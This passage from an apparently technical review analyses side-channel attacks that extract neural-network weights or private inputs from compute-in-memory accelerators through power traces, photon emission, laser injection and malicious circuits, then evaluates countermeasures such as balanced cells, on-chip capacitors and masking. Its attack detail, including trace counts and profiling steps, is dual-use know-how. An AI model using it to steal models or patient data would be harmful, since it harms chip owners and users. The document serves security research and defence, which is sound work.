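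Separating the layers seems to be the easier part. In Sapui's simulations, a simple classifier used the frequencies in a section of the trace to identify the layer, with 92% accuracy at low decoupling and 84% at high decoupling.

### Learning the traces of known weights

Correlation power analysis needs a formula for the current, but real chips depart from any simple formula. Their cells deviate from the nominal resistance, their wires lose voltage, and their comparators switch slightly too early or too late. Most of these distortions repeat on every run, so a profiling attack can learn them from traces recorded with known weights, without the attacker having to explain each one.

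For the three-layer network, Sapui describes a profiling attack that first cuts each trace into sections by layer. It then uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation between traces. Keeping only enough patterns to account for 90% of the variation removes much of the noise. For each candidate, the attack calculates the average and spread of the known traces. It then uses these to calculate how probable the victim's traces would be under each candidate, and combines the results from all the layers.

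The profiling attack handles distorted and overlapping signals better than plain correlation does. An attacker can build a description for each of the 16 values of one 4-bit weight, but still can't build one for each of the 2⁶⁴ combinations of 16 weights. The results for the three-layer network are correlations and estimates derived from them, so they don't show how many weights the profiling attack would recover.

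The bigger difficulty is getting the known traces. To learn what trace each weight value produces on the victim's own chip, the attacker would have to write those values into its cells, which would erase the secret weights. They could record the victim's traces first and overwrite the weights afterwards, if the chip allows it. That would work better for magnetic memory than for resistive RAM, where each new write changes the cell's deviation. Rewriting would not change the distortions from wires and comparators.

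The alternative is to practise on a second chip, whose cells have different deviations. With the 16 conductance levels of the earlier example, neighbouring levels are 6.6 µS apart, so a shift of more than 3.3 µS brings a cell closer to another level than to its own. If a 50 µS cell varies from chip to chip with a standard deviation of 10%, or 5 µS, an attacker using average values from other chips would misjudge about half of such cells, even with unlimited traces.

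Checking and correcting each cell during programming would reduce these deviations. That improves the network's accuracy, but it also makes the chips more alike, so a profile from one would fit another better.

Sapui claims that a trained attack transfers between boards only for the hyperdimensional classifier on FPGAs. That classifier stores its secret as digital bits, so the result doesn't show that a profile of analogue cells would transfer.

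### Recovering the architecture or the input instead

Two simulation studies of resistive RAM accelerators report more complete results than Sapui, but they don't recover weights. Both come from Wei Lu's group at the University of Michigan, use the same model of a 28 nm chip, and assume that an attacker can measure individual tiles.

Wang and colleagues recovered the architecture of LeNet by testing guesses, but with only a handful of candidates at each step. The first layer has three colour channels and fits within 128 rows, so its kernel can be at most 6 weights wide, and in practice is probably 1, 3 or 5. For an image W pixels wide, a kernel of width K, a border of P added pixels and a step of S pixels, the output width is:

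(W − K + 2P) / S + 1

An image 32 pixels wide gives an output 28 pixels wide if the kernel size K = 5, the padding P = 0 and the stride S = 1. The attacker can infer the output size from the number of operations in the trace, then check which kernel fits.

The same formula helped find a pooling step, which shrinks the image between layers. The second layer's output is 10 pixels wide. The layer's input could have been 14 pixels wide after pooling, or 28 pixels wide without pooling if the kernel moved three pixels at a time. The second layer started after a delay, which suggested pooling.

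The recovered architecture has about 61,800 weights, which an attacker would still have to recover or replace by training a new network.

*PowerGAN* instead recovers a user's private input, such as a brain scan processed by a tumour-detection chip. The attacker feeds other scans into the chip, records the first layer's power consumption, and trains a neural network to reconstruct images from these measurements. The attacker doesn't need to know the chip's weights, because the training data already reflect their effect.

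The simulated chip receives each 8-bit pixel one bit at a time, so the attack weights the array power P_i for bit i by the bit's place value:

P = Σ 2^i × P_i, for i = 0 to 7

Calculating P at every position of the sliding kernel produces a blurred map of the image. The energy of the ADCs gives a second map. The attack then uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 20% of the largest signal almost completely hid the brain in the maps, but the reconstructed images still showed the tumour and the main structures.

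Fine details are less reliable. The network has learned what brains look like, so it can fill gaps with plausible anatomy. At higher noise, some images lost folds of the brain or gained folds that weren't in the original. The study randomly divided 3,143 scans into training and test sets. If neighbouring slices of the same brain ended up in both, the test was easier than an attack on a new patient.

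A private scan may pass through the chip only once, so an attacker trying to recover it can't average repeated measurements, as an attacker trying to recover weights can. But the attacker can train the attack on the victim's own chip, because new inputs don't erase the weights. A second chip would need the same weights, and *PowerGAN* does not test whether an attack trained on one chip would work on another.

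## Separating one weight from the sum

To recover individual weights, an attacker has to attribute part of the current to one cell. This is hard in a crossbar because each converter receives the summed current of a whole column, and many converters run at the same time from the same power supply. Wu and colleagues list both problems among the challenges of stealing weights by measuring power.

An attacker who controls the inputs can activate a single row, so that each column carries the current of only one cell. This only partly separates the weights, because the supply current still gives little more than the row's sum. The published ways around this limit all require extra access or a special feature of the chip, and some of these requirements are much more realistic than others.

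### How a converter's power depends on the current

The ADCs can use far more power than the cells, and their power use also depends on the weights. One common design, the integrate-and-fire converter, collects the column current on a capacitor. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the converter produces a pulse, empties the capacitor and starts again. The number of pulses during a read gives the digital result. If I is the column current, C the capacitance and V the threshold voltage, the pulse rate is:

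f = I / (C × V)

With a capacitance of 100 femtofarads and a threshold of 0.5 V, a current of 1 µA produces 20 million pulses per second and 4 µA produces 80 million. Every pulse switches transistors, which draw current from the supply, so a cell with a higher conductance makes the converter use more power.

This doesn't automatically separate the columns. In the earlier example, row 1 sends 1 and 4 µA to the two columns, and row 2 sends 3 and 2 µA. In a one-microsecond read, the converters produce 20 and 80 pulses for row 1, and 60 and 40 for row 2. Each row produces 100 pulses in total, so their average power is the same.

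The pulse rates are more informative. The frequency spectrum of the trace would show rates of 20 and 80 MHz for row 1, and 40 and 60 MHz for row 2, but not which column has which rate. With two converters, an attacker could probably work out the values. With 128 running at once, the pulse rates and their multiples would overlap, and the attacker would again have trouble finding one weight.

### Weight recovery from a tampered chip

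Wu and colleagues avoid the overlap by assuming that the chip contains a malicious circuit, added during design or manufacture, that silences all the converters except one. If only one row is active, the remaining signal depends on a single cell. The attacker then compares the spectrum of the trace with a library of spectra for known currents.

The study is a simulation. Its network has 400 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, giving 41,000 weights, and recognises handwritten digits with about 93% accuracy. The simulation includes variation between cells and in the converters, as well as noise like that of a neighbouring processor. The attacker knows the number and size of the layers.

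Wu and colleagues report that they recovered more than 90% of the weights with each of four memory technologies, and that the copied network was nearly as accurate as the original. They missed the weights whose cells drew too little current to make the converter pulse. The recovered weights are known only to the nearest converter step, so they are not necessarily exact.

The current of one cell is also very small for a converter built to measure a whole column. If a converter with 256 steps has to cover 400 cells at full conductance, each step corresponds to about 1.6 such cells, and a single cell would never register. The high recovery rates suggest that the simulated converters covered a much smaller range. That is a reasonable design choice, because the inputs and weights of a real network are rarely all at their maximum, but the recovery rates depend on it.

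According to the study, recovering the weights without the malicious circuit is likely to be harder, because the attacker would have to work out which weight caused which part of the signal. The study is good evidence that an isolated converter reveals a lot about the current it converts, but someone who buys an untampered chip would first need another way to isolate the converter.

### Does a finer converter help the attacker?

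Two simulation studies seem to disagree on whether a higher-resolution converter makes weights easier to recover. In Wu and colleagues' study, adding two bits of resolution raised the share of recovered weights from 94.4% to 97.8% for one type of resistive RAM and from 64.1% to 97.1% for a ferroelectric transistor memory, so the claim of "over 90%" doesn't hold for every converter they tested. In Sapui's Karlsruhe thesis, by contrast, the median number of traces an attack needed rose from 360 with a 6-bit converter to 540 with a 10-bit one.

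These results are compatible because they measure different things. Wu and colleagues measure how many weights can be detected, which correlates with how precisely the attacker learns their values. Sapui measures the effort needed to distinguish the correct candidate from the others.

A 6-bit converter with a range of 100 µA has steps about 1.6 µA wide, so currents of 39.5 and 40.2 µA fall into the same step and produce the same output. If the attacker relies on the converter's switching, no number of traces will separate these two values. With 10 bits, each step is about 0.1 µA wide, and the two currents are seven steps apart.

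The finer converter may still give a weaker signal for each difference. By the trace formula, an increase from 360 to 540 traces corresponds to a drop of about 18% in the correlation. One plausible explanation is that each of the finer converter's smaller decisions switches less charge and so stands out less from the noise.

The need for extra traces offers little protection because each takes only a microsecond. Reducing the converter's resolution could protect the weights better. Wu and colleagues suggest that a converter with only four or eight steps would prevent the recovery of most weights, but would also severely limit the size of the workloads the chip could handle.

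### Isolating a weight with chosen inputs

On some chips, an attacker does not need a malicious circuit because many columns share one converter, which designers often do to save space. *TraceFormer* (Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this to read weights from an analogue array. The attacker activates one row, and the chip connects the columns to the converter one at a time, so each conversion depends on only one weight. A neural network, trained on traces with known outputs, translates the converter's power trace into a digital value.

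The evidence for the translation comes from measured power, which makes it stronger in one respect than a pure simulation. However, the experiment had no crossbar and no stored weights. A microcontroller generated pulses in place of the converter's analogue part, and an FPGA counted them as the digital part would. After training on 25,600 traces, 100 for each possible 8-bit output, the network identified the output from new traces with 93% accuracy.

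The network predicts each of the eight bits separately. If 93% is the share of correct bits, only about 56% of the outputs would be completely correct. The training and test traces also came from the same equipment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would work on another chip.

The network in this experiment learned to distinguish 256 outputs. If the converter's range covers a whole column, a single cell might produce only the lowest few, and most of that precision would be of no use for reading one weight.

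The method also assumes that the attacker can measure the active converter's supply. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues point out that chips often have a separate supply for their analogue parts. But if several converters share that supply, the trace combines several weights again. In the architecture study by Wang and colleagues, for example, each simulated tile has four converters.

In *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro*, Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026) measured the power consumption of a 28 nm analogue chip, but their measurements concern inputs rather than weights. They describe their work as the first power side-channel analysis of a fabricated analogue compute-in-memory circuit. The chip stores its weights in SRAM and sums charges on capacitors instead of currents through resistive cells.

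From each short section of the trace, they estimated how many inputs to the array were active. These estimates were enough to reconstruct a recognisable brain scan, with a structural similarity of up to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The experiment confirms that a real chip leaks information through its power supply. It does not address how to separate individual weights, because the reconstruction needed only the total activity of the array.

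### Using light to select a place on the chip

Optical methods separate cells by their position. Transistors emit a few photons when current flows through them, and a sensitive camera can record where the light comes from. The attacker has to open the package but doesn't need to touch the circuit, so researchers call the method semi-invasive.

*A Method for Reverse Engineering Neural Network Parameters from Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (Read, Li and Yu, 2022) uses photon emission to attack weights in non-volatile memory. *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2024) cites an accuracy of 99% for this attack. It does not specify whether this is the share of weights identified or a measure of how close the estimates were, so the figure is hard to compare with the others.

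Position greatly helps the attacker, because two columns that contribute to the same supply current still lie in different places. But the light that passes through silicon has a wavelength of about a micrometre, larger than many modern memory cells, so a camera could separate two converters more easily than two neighbouring cells.

Laser fault injection adds current at a chosen place. In *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing*, Rahman and Burleson (2025) simulated this in an array of 256 × 128 cells with one transistor per cell. Their attacker can measure the current of each column but can't control the inputs.

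In the simulation, some of the injected current reaches the column output, and how much depends on the cell's resistance. An injection of 20 µA changes the column current by 4.59 µA for a 5 kΩ cell, but by only 1.37 µA for a 20 kΩ cell. Rahman and Burleson fitted a straight line to such results:

R = 1.501 × s − 1.47

R is the resistance in kilohms, and s is the injected current divided by the change it causes. For the 5 kΩ cell, s is 20 / 4.59 ≈ 4.36, which gives an estimate of 5.07 kΩ. The line looks like that of a current divider, in which the injected current splits between the memristor and another path of about 1.5 kΩ.

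The paper claims an accuracy of up to 99.7%. This figure appears to come from the 0.3% error for one 10 kΩ test cell, and 10 kΩ was one of the five resistances used for calibration. For a 17 kΩ cell, a resistance not used for calibration, the error was 0.35% with several test currents and 2.35% with only two. When the injected currents were outside the calibrated range, the error for the 10 kΩ cell rose to 5.75%.

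These errors matter if each cell stores one of many levels. Cells between 5 and 20 kΩ have conductances between 200 and 50 µS, so 16 evenly spaced levels would be 10 µS apart. At 10 kΩ, an error of 0.3% is about 0.3 µS, but an error of 5.75% is close to 6 µS, which is more than half the spacing and could make the attacker choose the neighbouring level.

The simulated attack is also easier than one with a real laser would be. Rahman and Burleson consider it impractical to aim at a single cell and propose moving a spot 1 to 50 µm wide across the array in overlapping steps. But the estimates come from simulating current injected into individual cells. With a wider spot, the attacker would have to separate the effects of several unknown resistances, which could greatly increase the errors.

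It is a strong assumption that an attacker can measure each column current. An attacker who could do that and also choose the inputs could read every weight directly, without a laser. The laser is therefore useful mainly against a chip that protects its inputs, for example with the keyed permutation that the same authors propose elsewhere. The laser must also stay weak, because in a second simulation, injected currents of 100 µA to 1.2 mA changed the stored resistance, and with it the weight that the attacker wants to read.

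### When the adder leaks instead of the cell

Compute-in-memory can also be digital. In the design that Mir and colleagues attack, each cell multiplies a stored bit by an input bit and passes the result to an adder tree, a circuit that adds the products in pairs until one total remains. The weights are in SRAM, which is volatile, but the signal comes from the adder tree, so resistive cells that fed the same kind of adder would have the same weakness.

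The attacker chooses inputs that leave only one 4-bit weight active. The power consumption of the adder tree then reveals the Hamming weight, which is the number of ones in the weight's binary form. A clustering algorithm sorts the traces into five groups, for zero to four ones. The groups with no ones and four ones each contain a single value, 0 and 15. The other three groups each contain several values. Three ones, for example, could mean 7, 11, 13 or 14.

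To resolve this, the attacker activates a second weight whose value is already known, and the adder combines the two. Adding 1 to the four candidates gives:

| Unknown weight | Sum with 1 | Sum in binary | Ones in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 1000 | 1 |
| 11 | 12 | 1100 | 2 |
| 13 | 14 | 1110 | 3 |
| 14 | 15 | 1111 | 4 |

Each candidate now has a different Hamming weight. The addition lets the attacker vary a secret that was fixed and ambiguous, as multiplication by a known input does in the microcontroller attack. Mir and colleagues recovered all the weights this way in a noise-free simulation of the logic gates. They expect the differences to survive noise, but did not test this.

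They simulated a small version of the design. The full design has 64 such units, each with its own adder tree. If the units receive the same inputs, as the columns of a crossbar do, selecting one row activates 64 weights at once. The attacker would then be measuring a sum again, unless they could observe the units separately.

The table compares the methods. None of the four studies based on power or lasers recovered weights from a fabricated array of resistive cells.

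| Study | What the attacker needs | Reported result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Malicious circuit in the chip, chosen inputs | Over 90% of weights, to the nearest converter step | Simulation |
| Siyadatzadeh and colleagues | Chosen inputs to each tile, access to the converter's supply | 93% accuracy for 8-bit converter outputs | Measured power of an emulated converter |
| Read and colleagues | Opened package, view of the emitted light | 99% accuracy | Figure cited by Mir and colleagues |
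| Rahman and Burleson | Laser, current of each column | Errors of 0.3% to 5.75% for test cells | Simulation |
| Mir and colleagues | Chosen inputs | 100% of 4-bit weights | Noise-free simulation, SRAM |

### What an incomplete copy is worth

A copy can work well without being exact. With a 5-bit converter, the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' copies differed from the original's by less than 2.65% in the worst case. At a recovery rate of 94.4%, about 2,300 of the 41,000 weights are missing. These belong to the cells with the lowest currents, and the attack assigns them the lowest possible conductance, which is usually close to the true value, so the missing weights do little damage. Losing the same number of weights at random could be much worse.

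Rounding is fairly harmless too. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the attacker knows each one to the nearest of 32 steps, each 0.0625 wide. The typical rounding error is then 0.0625/√12 ≈ 0.018, or 6% of the typical weight. When a neuron adds up many inputs, the independent errors partly cancel, so the error in the sum is also around 6% of its normal variation.

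Wu and colleagues found that recovering more weights did not always make the copy more accurate, because the converter sometimes assigns a single cell's current to a slightly wrong value. A few copies were more accurate than the original. They suspect that the original's training had stopped at a poor solution. The differences are small enough that chance could also explain them.

If an attack reads an 8-bit weight one bit at a time, as *TraceFormer* does with converter outputs, a mistake in the highest bit shifts the value by half its range. A few such mistakes could hurt a network more than rounding every weight. The percentage of weights recovered is therefore a poor measure of the copy's quality without the size of the errors.

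Digit recognition is also an easy test. The network has only two layers of weights, so errors have little chance to build up, and anyone can train a similar one on public data. The results are encouraging for an attacker, but a deep network for a harder task may not tolerate errors as well.

### How the effort grows with the number of weights

If the attacker isolates one weight at a time, the number of measurements grows in proportion to the number of weights. At 500 traces per weight and one microsecond per trace, 41,000 weights take about 20 seconds and a million take a little over eight minutes, so measurement time is not much of an obstacle for a power attack.

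The amount of data could be a problem. Wu and colleagues recommend at least 10 billion samples per second, or 10,000 in a one-microsecond trace. At 500 traces per weight, a million weights would produce five trillion samples, unless the oscilloscope averages repeated traces before storing them.

The time needed by methods that move a laser also grows in proportion to the number of cells, but each measurement takes much longer. If each cell took one second, the 32,768 cells in Rahman and Burleson's array would take about nine hours, and a million cells would take nearly 12 days. The equipment would have to stay aligned throughout.

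The attacker can activate rows one at a time only in the first layer, so for a deep network the position of the weights is a bigger problem than their number. The first layer holds 40,000 of the 41,000 weights in the network that Wu and colleagues simulated, but only 450 of about 61,800 (0.7%) in the architecture study's version of LeNet.

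## Making the currents equal or hiding them from the supply

A designer can make a stored zero and a stored one draw the same current, or power the memory so that the current from the outside supply doesn't vary with each read.

A simple countermeasure is to swap which resistance state means 0 and which means 1 in part of each word. *Comprehensive Study of Side-Channel Attack on Emerging Non-Volatile Memories* tested this on 128-bit words in simulated resistive RAM. Swapping the labels of 32 bits raised the number of read traces needed to reveal the first key byte from 200 to 350, but swapping 64 left it at about 200. The weak protection is expected, because swapping the labels of a byte only reverses the sign of its correlation. To remove the difference in current, the chip has to store each bit together with its inverse.

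### Two junctions for each bit

A complementary magnetic cell has two junctions, one parallel and the other antiparallel, and changing the bit swaps their states. In the worked example, the parallel junction draws 12.6 µA and the antiparallel one 5.9 µA, so the cell draws 18.5 µA for either bit. A byte then always draws about 148 µA, instead of between 47 and 100 µA depending on its value.

The sense amplifier compares the two junctions with each other, so its margin is the full gap of 6.6 µA, twice what it would be against a midpoint reference. The designer can therefore make the total currents equal without giving up reliable reads.

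Real junctions differ, and the totals are then only nearly equal. Suppose junction A has 10% more resistance than it should in both states, while junction B is exactly right:

| Stored bit | Junction A | Junction B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parallel, 11.7 µA | Antiparallel, 5.9 µA | 17.6 µA |
| 1 | Antiparallel, 5.4 µA | Parallel, 12.6 µA | 18.0 µA |

The remaining difference is 0.4 µA, about 6% of the original gap. If noise dominates the measurement, an attacker would need roughly 280 times as many traces to detect it. The attacker also can't predict its direction, because a one draws less current than a zero in a cell where B has the higher resistance. The Hamming weight of a word therefore predicts its total current poorly.

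An imperfectly balanced cell could hide a fixed weight better than it hides a key, which the chip combines with changing data. The mismatch lowered the cell's current by 0.5 to 0.9 µA, more than changing the bit does. An attacker who measures 17.6 µA can't tell a zero in this cell from a one in a cell with slightly different junctions without profiling the victim's own cells.

### Balanced magnetic cells in simulation

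In *S-ALSA*, Yang, Degada and Thapliyal (2026) combined a new sense amplifier with complementary cells of four transistors and two junctions each. They simulated 4 × 4 arrays in 65 nm technology, with each read returning four bits. The arrays held intermediate values of PRESENT-80, a cipher for small devices, and the attack tested guesses for four bits of the key at a time.

The amplifier is adiabatic, meaning its supply voltage rises and falls gradually and part of the energy returns to the supply instead of turning into heat. Yang and colleagues expected this to make the power consumption both lower and more even. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest read energy over all 16 stored values, as a share of the highest. SOT-STT-MRAM is a variant of MRAM that uses an additional metal layer for writing.

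| Cell | Amplifier | STT-MRAM | SOT-STT-MRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One junction | Conventional | 11.58% | 8.48% |
| One junction | Adiabatic | 11.67% | 6.15% |
| Two junctions | Conventional | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Two junctions | Adiabatic | 2.14% | 0.0027% |

With one-junction cells, the correct key guess reached a correlation of about 0.985, even with the new amplifier. With two-junction cells, all the guesses had correlations near 0.1, and the correct one didn't stand out.

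The protection comes from the cells. Yang and colleagues write that the new amplifier reduces the energy spread of balanced STT-MRAM by a further factor of 5.44, but by their own figures it rises from 0.17% to 2.14%. The factor of 5.44 matches the reduction from one-junction to two-junction cells with the new amplifier, so they seem to have compared the wrong columns. The amplifier made the balanced cells more uniform only in SOT-STT-MRAM.

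Balancing used no extra energy in these simulations. At 12.5 MHz, an STT-MRAM array with the new amplifier used 12.2 femtojoules per cycle with balanced cells and 13.8 with ordinary ones. In the worked example, the reference that an ordinary cell needs draws about 9.2 µA, so the two together draw 21.8 µA for one bit value and 15.1 µA for the other. The average is 18.5 µA, the same as for the balanced cell, which may explain why balancing didn't increase energy use.

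The amplifier used as much as 80% less energy than a conventional one, but Yang and colleagues simulated it only at 2 to 25 MHz. An adiabatic circuit loses about (RC/T) × CV² of energy per transition, where R is the transistor resistance, C the load capacitance, V the voltage and T the time the voltage takes to change. T is shorter in a fast accelerator, so the circuit would save less energy there.

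The main gap in the evidence is mismatch between the two junctions in a cell. Yang and colleagues varied the TMR between 150% and 250%, but they did so for the whole array at once and only to measure energy. They report no attack on cells whose two junctions differ, so the correlations near 0.1 are for almost perfectly matched cells. The arrays were also tiny, and the secret was a cipher key rather than network weights.

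### Balancing an array and its comparators

Sapui applied the same idea to the in-memory XOR circuit by adding a second array that holds the inverse of the key and of the cipher's table. This doubled the total size from 257 × 8 to 257 × 16 cells. Each operation now activates 16 high-resistance and 16 low-resistance cells, whatever the data. In a simulation with resistive RAM, the attack failed with one million traces, but it had recovered the key byte from the unprotected design after about 211. Sapui still expects the remaining variation between cells to reveal the key eventually.

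It isn't clear why this protection works so well. If a key bit and a table bit are both zero, the magnetic cells from the example draw 25.1 µA in the original column and 11.8 µA in its inverse. If the bits differ, each column draws 18.5 µA. The total is about 37 µA in both cases, but the sum of the cell currents could not have revealed the key in the unprotected design either. Inverting both inputs of an XOR also leaves its output unchanged, so the comparators in the two halves would produce the same bit, and the activity of both would reveal it. The comparators probably need balancing too, perhaps with opposite outputs in the second half, but Sapui doesn't describe this.

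A second Karlsruhe design balances only the comparators. A comparator charges one side of its circuit and discharges the other, and which side it charges depends on which input is larger. In *Power Side-Channel Analysis and Mitigation for Neural Network Accelerators*, Sapui and Tahoori (2024) add a copy of each comparator with the inputs swapped, so that whichever side one charges, the other discharges. In their simulation of a memristor crossbar running a neural network, the unprotected converters leaked within 7,000 traces and the complete circuit within 8,000. With the duplicate comparators, neither a correlation attack nor a t-test found leakage in one million traces.

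This raised power consumption by 50.25%, compared with 100% for duplicating the whole circuit. The extra area doesn't grow with the network, because the network shares the converters.

Protecting the comparators is enough only if the cells themselves reveal little. Sapui and Tahoori found no leakage from the crossbar alone in a million traces, but Sapui's later thesis estimates that 435 traces are enough for a resistive RAM column while its wire charges. The 2024 attack used a Hamming weight model, which fits analogue currents badly. That could explain why the correlation attack failed, but not the t-test, which also found no leakage but doesn't use such a model. The two simulations may store weights differently. Until someone resolves the contradiction, designers can't assume that this protection is enough.

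Digital compute-in-memory needs balanced adders instead. *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* reports that a balanced-path design significantly improved resistance to weight extraction. The arrays use SRAM, so the result concerns the digital circuits, not resistive cells.

### Balanced groups of physical memristors

In *Power-balanced Memristive Cryptographic Implementation Against Side Channel Attacks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) test one form of balancing on physical memristors, though for logic rather than stored weights. They build logic gates from memristors that change resistance as they compute, and run each gate alongside others chosen to keep the group's total power constant.

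For example, a NOR gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs, p and q, are 0. Chen and colleagues add a gate for "q and not p" and one that copies p. Exactly one of the three outputs is 1 for any input:

| p | q | NOR | q and not p | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every read therefore involves one device in the low-resistance state and two in the high-resistance state. The write currents also balance, because each input produces the same three kinds of write in a different order.

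The team applied this method to a small cipher component with 59 NOR gates. The unprotected circuit needs 8 memristors, which it reuses, and the protected one needs 24. On real devices, each memristor's current varied irregularly from step to step, while the group's total current stayed fairly constant. The team shows these measurements for one group, one key and one input.

The leakage test used 64 simulated traces. The protected circuit passed, even with a 30% variation between cycles, but so few traces can reveal only large differences. With two equal sets of 32, a difference has to exceed about 1.1 standard deviations to reach a t-value of 4.5. With a million traces, 0.009 standard deviations would be enough. The physical experiment shows that real memristors can roughly balance each other, but it gives little evidence of how well they would withstand an attacker who collects many traces.

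### Powering the array from a capacitor

SecNVM, which Nagarajan, Ahmed and colleagues published in 2021, leaves the cells' currents unequal but isolates the cells from the external supply. According to the abstract in StorageNewsletter's *SecNVM, Power Side-Channel Elimination Using On-Chip Capacitors for Highly Secure Emerging NVM*, an on-chip capacitor powers each read or write, and a voltage regulator keeps the array's voltage steady while the capacitor discharges. After each operation, the circuit discards the remaining charge and refills the capacitor.

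Emptying the capacitor before recharging it is essential because it makes every refill the same size. If a read lasts 10 nanoseconds, the byte 00000000 in the worked example uses about 1.0 picocoulomb of charge and 11111111 uses about 0.47. If the supply replaced only the charge that the read had used, an attacker could measure the same difference a moment later.

A 10-picofarad capacitor charged to 1 V holds 10 picocoulombs, so the circuit would discard at least 90% of the charge after each of these reads. A smaller capacitor would waste less, but its voltage would fall further during the read and the regulator would have more to correct. A designer could also reduce the waste by stopping the discharge at a fixed voltage instead of zero, as long as every read ends above that voltage.

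The reported slowdown is 0.53 to 1.2% on standard processor benchmarks, but the abstract recommends SecNVM only for small, security-critical blocks of memory, to limit the overhead. A 16-byte cipher key fits that restriction much better than a network's weights, which may fill most of the chip's memory.

Isolation protects only the external supply line. The array's current on the chip still produces magnetic fields, and its transistors still emit light. An attacker who opens the package could also try to measure the current between the capacitor and the array. SecNVM would have to be tested against each of these methods separately.

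Balanced cells have a different weakness. Their currents add up to a constant only if the attacker measures them together. Two junctions in the same cell are so close that an electromagnetic probe or a camera would have trouble separating them. The two halves of Sapui's array are further apart and might be easier to distinguish. Complementary storage gives every word the same Hamming weight, but impedance measurements might still distinguish the words, because Awal and Rahman found differences between words with the same Hamming weight. Yang and colleagues tested only against an attacker who measures the supply current through a resistor.

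### Weights with more than two levels

A network can store each bit of a digital weight in a complementary cell, so binary balancing works for any number of bits. Analogue weights are harder to balance. The constant-sum pair described earlier has two cells whose conductances always add up to 102 µS, but each cell is in series with a transistor, whose resistance changes the total. The table assumes that each transistor has a resistance of 2 kΩ.

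| Weight | Cell conductances | Sum for the cells alone | Sum including the transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 and 51 µS | 102 µS | 92.6 µS |
| −0.4 or +0.4 | 71 and 31 µS | 102 µS | 91.4 µS |
| −1 or +1 | 101 and 1 µS | 102 µS | 85.0 µS |

Changing a weight's sign only swaps the two cells, so the sign stays hidden. The magnitude is still exposed because changing it changes the pair of conductances, for example from 51 and 51 µS to 71 and 31 µS, even though the sum stays the same. A binary pair avoids this problem because it always has the same two resistances, in one order or the other.

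The loss of conductance is roughly proportional to the square of the weight, so a row's total current would reveal the sum of its squared weights. This is still one number per row, and the signal is about eleven times smaller than for a pair with its inactive cell at the minimum. A designer could reduce the signal further by programming each pair to a constant measured current. But column wires that are still charging also respond nonlinearly, and correcting for one effect may not remove the other.

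The converter needs separate protection because it receives the difference between the two currents, which depends on the weights. Adding a duplicate with swapped inputs protects a comparator that only indicates which input is larger. An integrate-and-fire converter would instead need a partner that produces fewer pulses whenever the converter produces more.

### What balancing costs

Designers choose these memories largely for their density and low energy use, and balancing reduces both advantages. Yang and colleagues estimate that their balanced cell is about 3.5 times as large as an ordinary one. It has four transistors, compared with six in an ordinary SRAM cell, so much of MRAM's density advantage over SRAM could disappear, though MRAM would still keep the weights without power.

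For multi-bit analogue weights, a designer could use complementary binary cells. A 4-bit weight would then take eight cells instead of two, and its bits would need separate columns or separate reads. Keeping the constant-sum pair avoids the extra cells but uses more energy. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, an energy-saving pair has an average conductance of about 26 µS, a quarter of the constant-sum pair's 102 µS. If energy-saving pairs accounted for a tenth of the chip's power, replacing them with constant-sum pairs would raise the total by about 30%.

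Masking, which combines secret values with random ones, is a useful comparison because its overhead is known from a real chip. *A threshold implementation based neural network accelerator* describes a masked 28 nm chip that withstood more than two million traces, with 64% more area and 5.5 times the energy. The balanced comparator appears to have much less overhead, at 50% more power, but that figure comes from a simulation.

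A designer might save area by balancing only the first layer, since an attacker needs that layer's weights to work out the inputs of later layers. In LeNet, that would mean balancing less than 1% of the weights. This would not protect a chip that reads its weights as digital words, because its read currents don't depend on the input. It could also fail if the attacker estimated the few missing weights from the chip's outputs.

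## Randomising, permuting and encrypting stored weights

A designer can also let the current vary with the stored bits and try to stop an observer from interpreting that variation. The simplest method is a fixed code, such as the partly swapped labels that did little to protect reads of resistive RAM. *Comprehensive Study of Side-Channel Attack on Emerging Non-Volatile Memories* also tested such codes on simulated writes.

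| Bits with swapped meaning | Write traces needed for the first key byte |
|---|---|
| None | 900 |
| 8 | 800 |
| 16 | 950 |
| 32 | 600 |
| 64 | 600 |

The best of these codes slowed the attack by 50 traces, and the other three made it faster. The attack predicts the Hamming distance between the old and new data, which swapping the 0 and 1 labels doesn't change. For example, two bits flip when 0110 replaces 0011, and two also flip with the labels swapped, when 1001 replaces 1100. The differences in the table are probably mostly due to chance, since the team gives only one rough count for each code.

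A fixed code hides the data only if all its words draw the same current. Complementary storage achieves this with 16 cells per byte, but 11 could be enough, because there are 462 ways to put exactly five ones in 11 cells and a byte has only 256 values. The chip would then need a circuit to translate each word back, and that circuit would handle the plain weight.

### Masking

Masking combines the secret, usually by XOR, with a random value called the mask, which changes from one operation to the next. One mask turns the byte 01101001 into 00001001 and another turns it into 11111111, so the Hamming weight (the number of ones) of the masked byte is 2 one time and 8 the next. If all 256 masks are equally likely, the masked byte has four ones on average whatever the secret is, so an attacker who averages a million reads learns nothing from the average.

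The chip also has to use the mask to recover the secret. Suppose it reads the mask and the masked byte at the same time. Where the secret has a 1, the two bits differ and add one 1 to the total. Where the secret has a 0, they are equal and add either none or two. The total has the same average for every secret, but it fluctuates more when the secret has more zeros.

An attacker can measure this fluctuation, but it takes longer. If the noise is ten times the current gap of one cell, separating neighbouring Hamming weights by four standard errors takes about 1,600 unmasked reads or about 320,000 masked ones. Designers can make this harder by splitting the secret into more random parts. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) note that masking can provide provable security, but its overhead grows quadratically.

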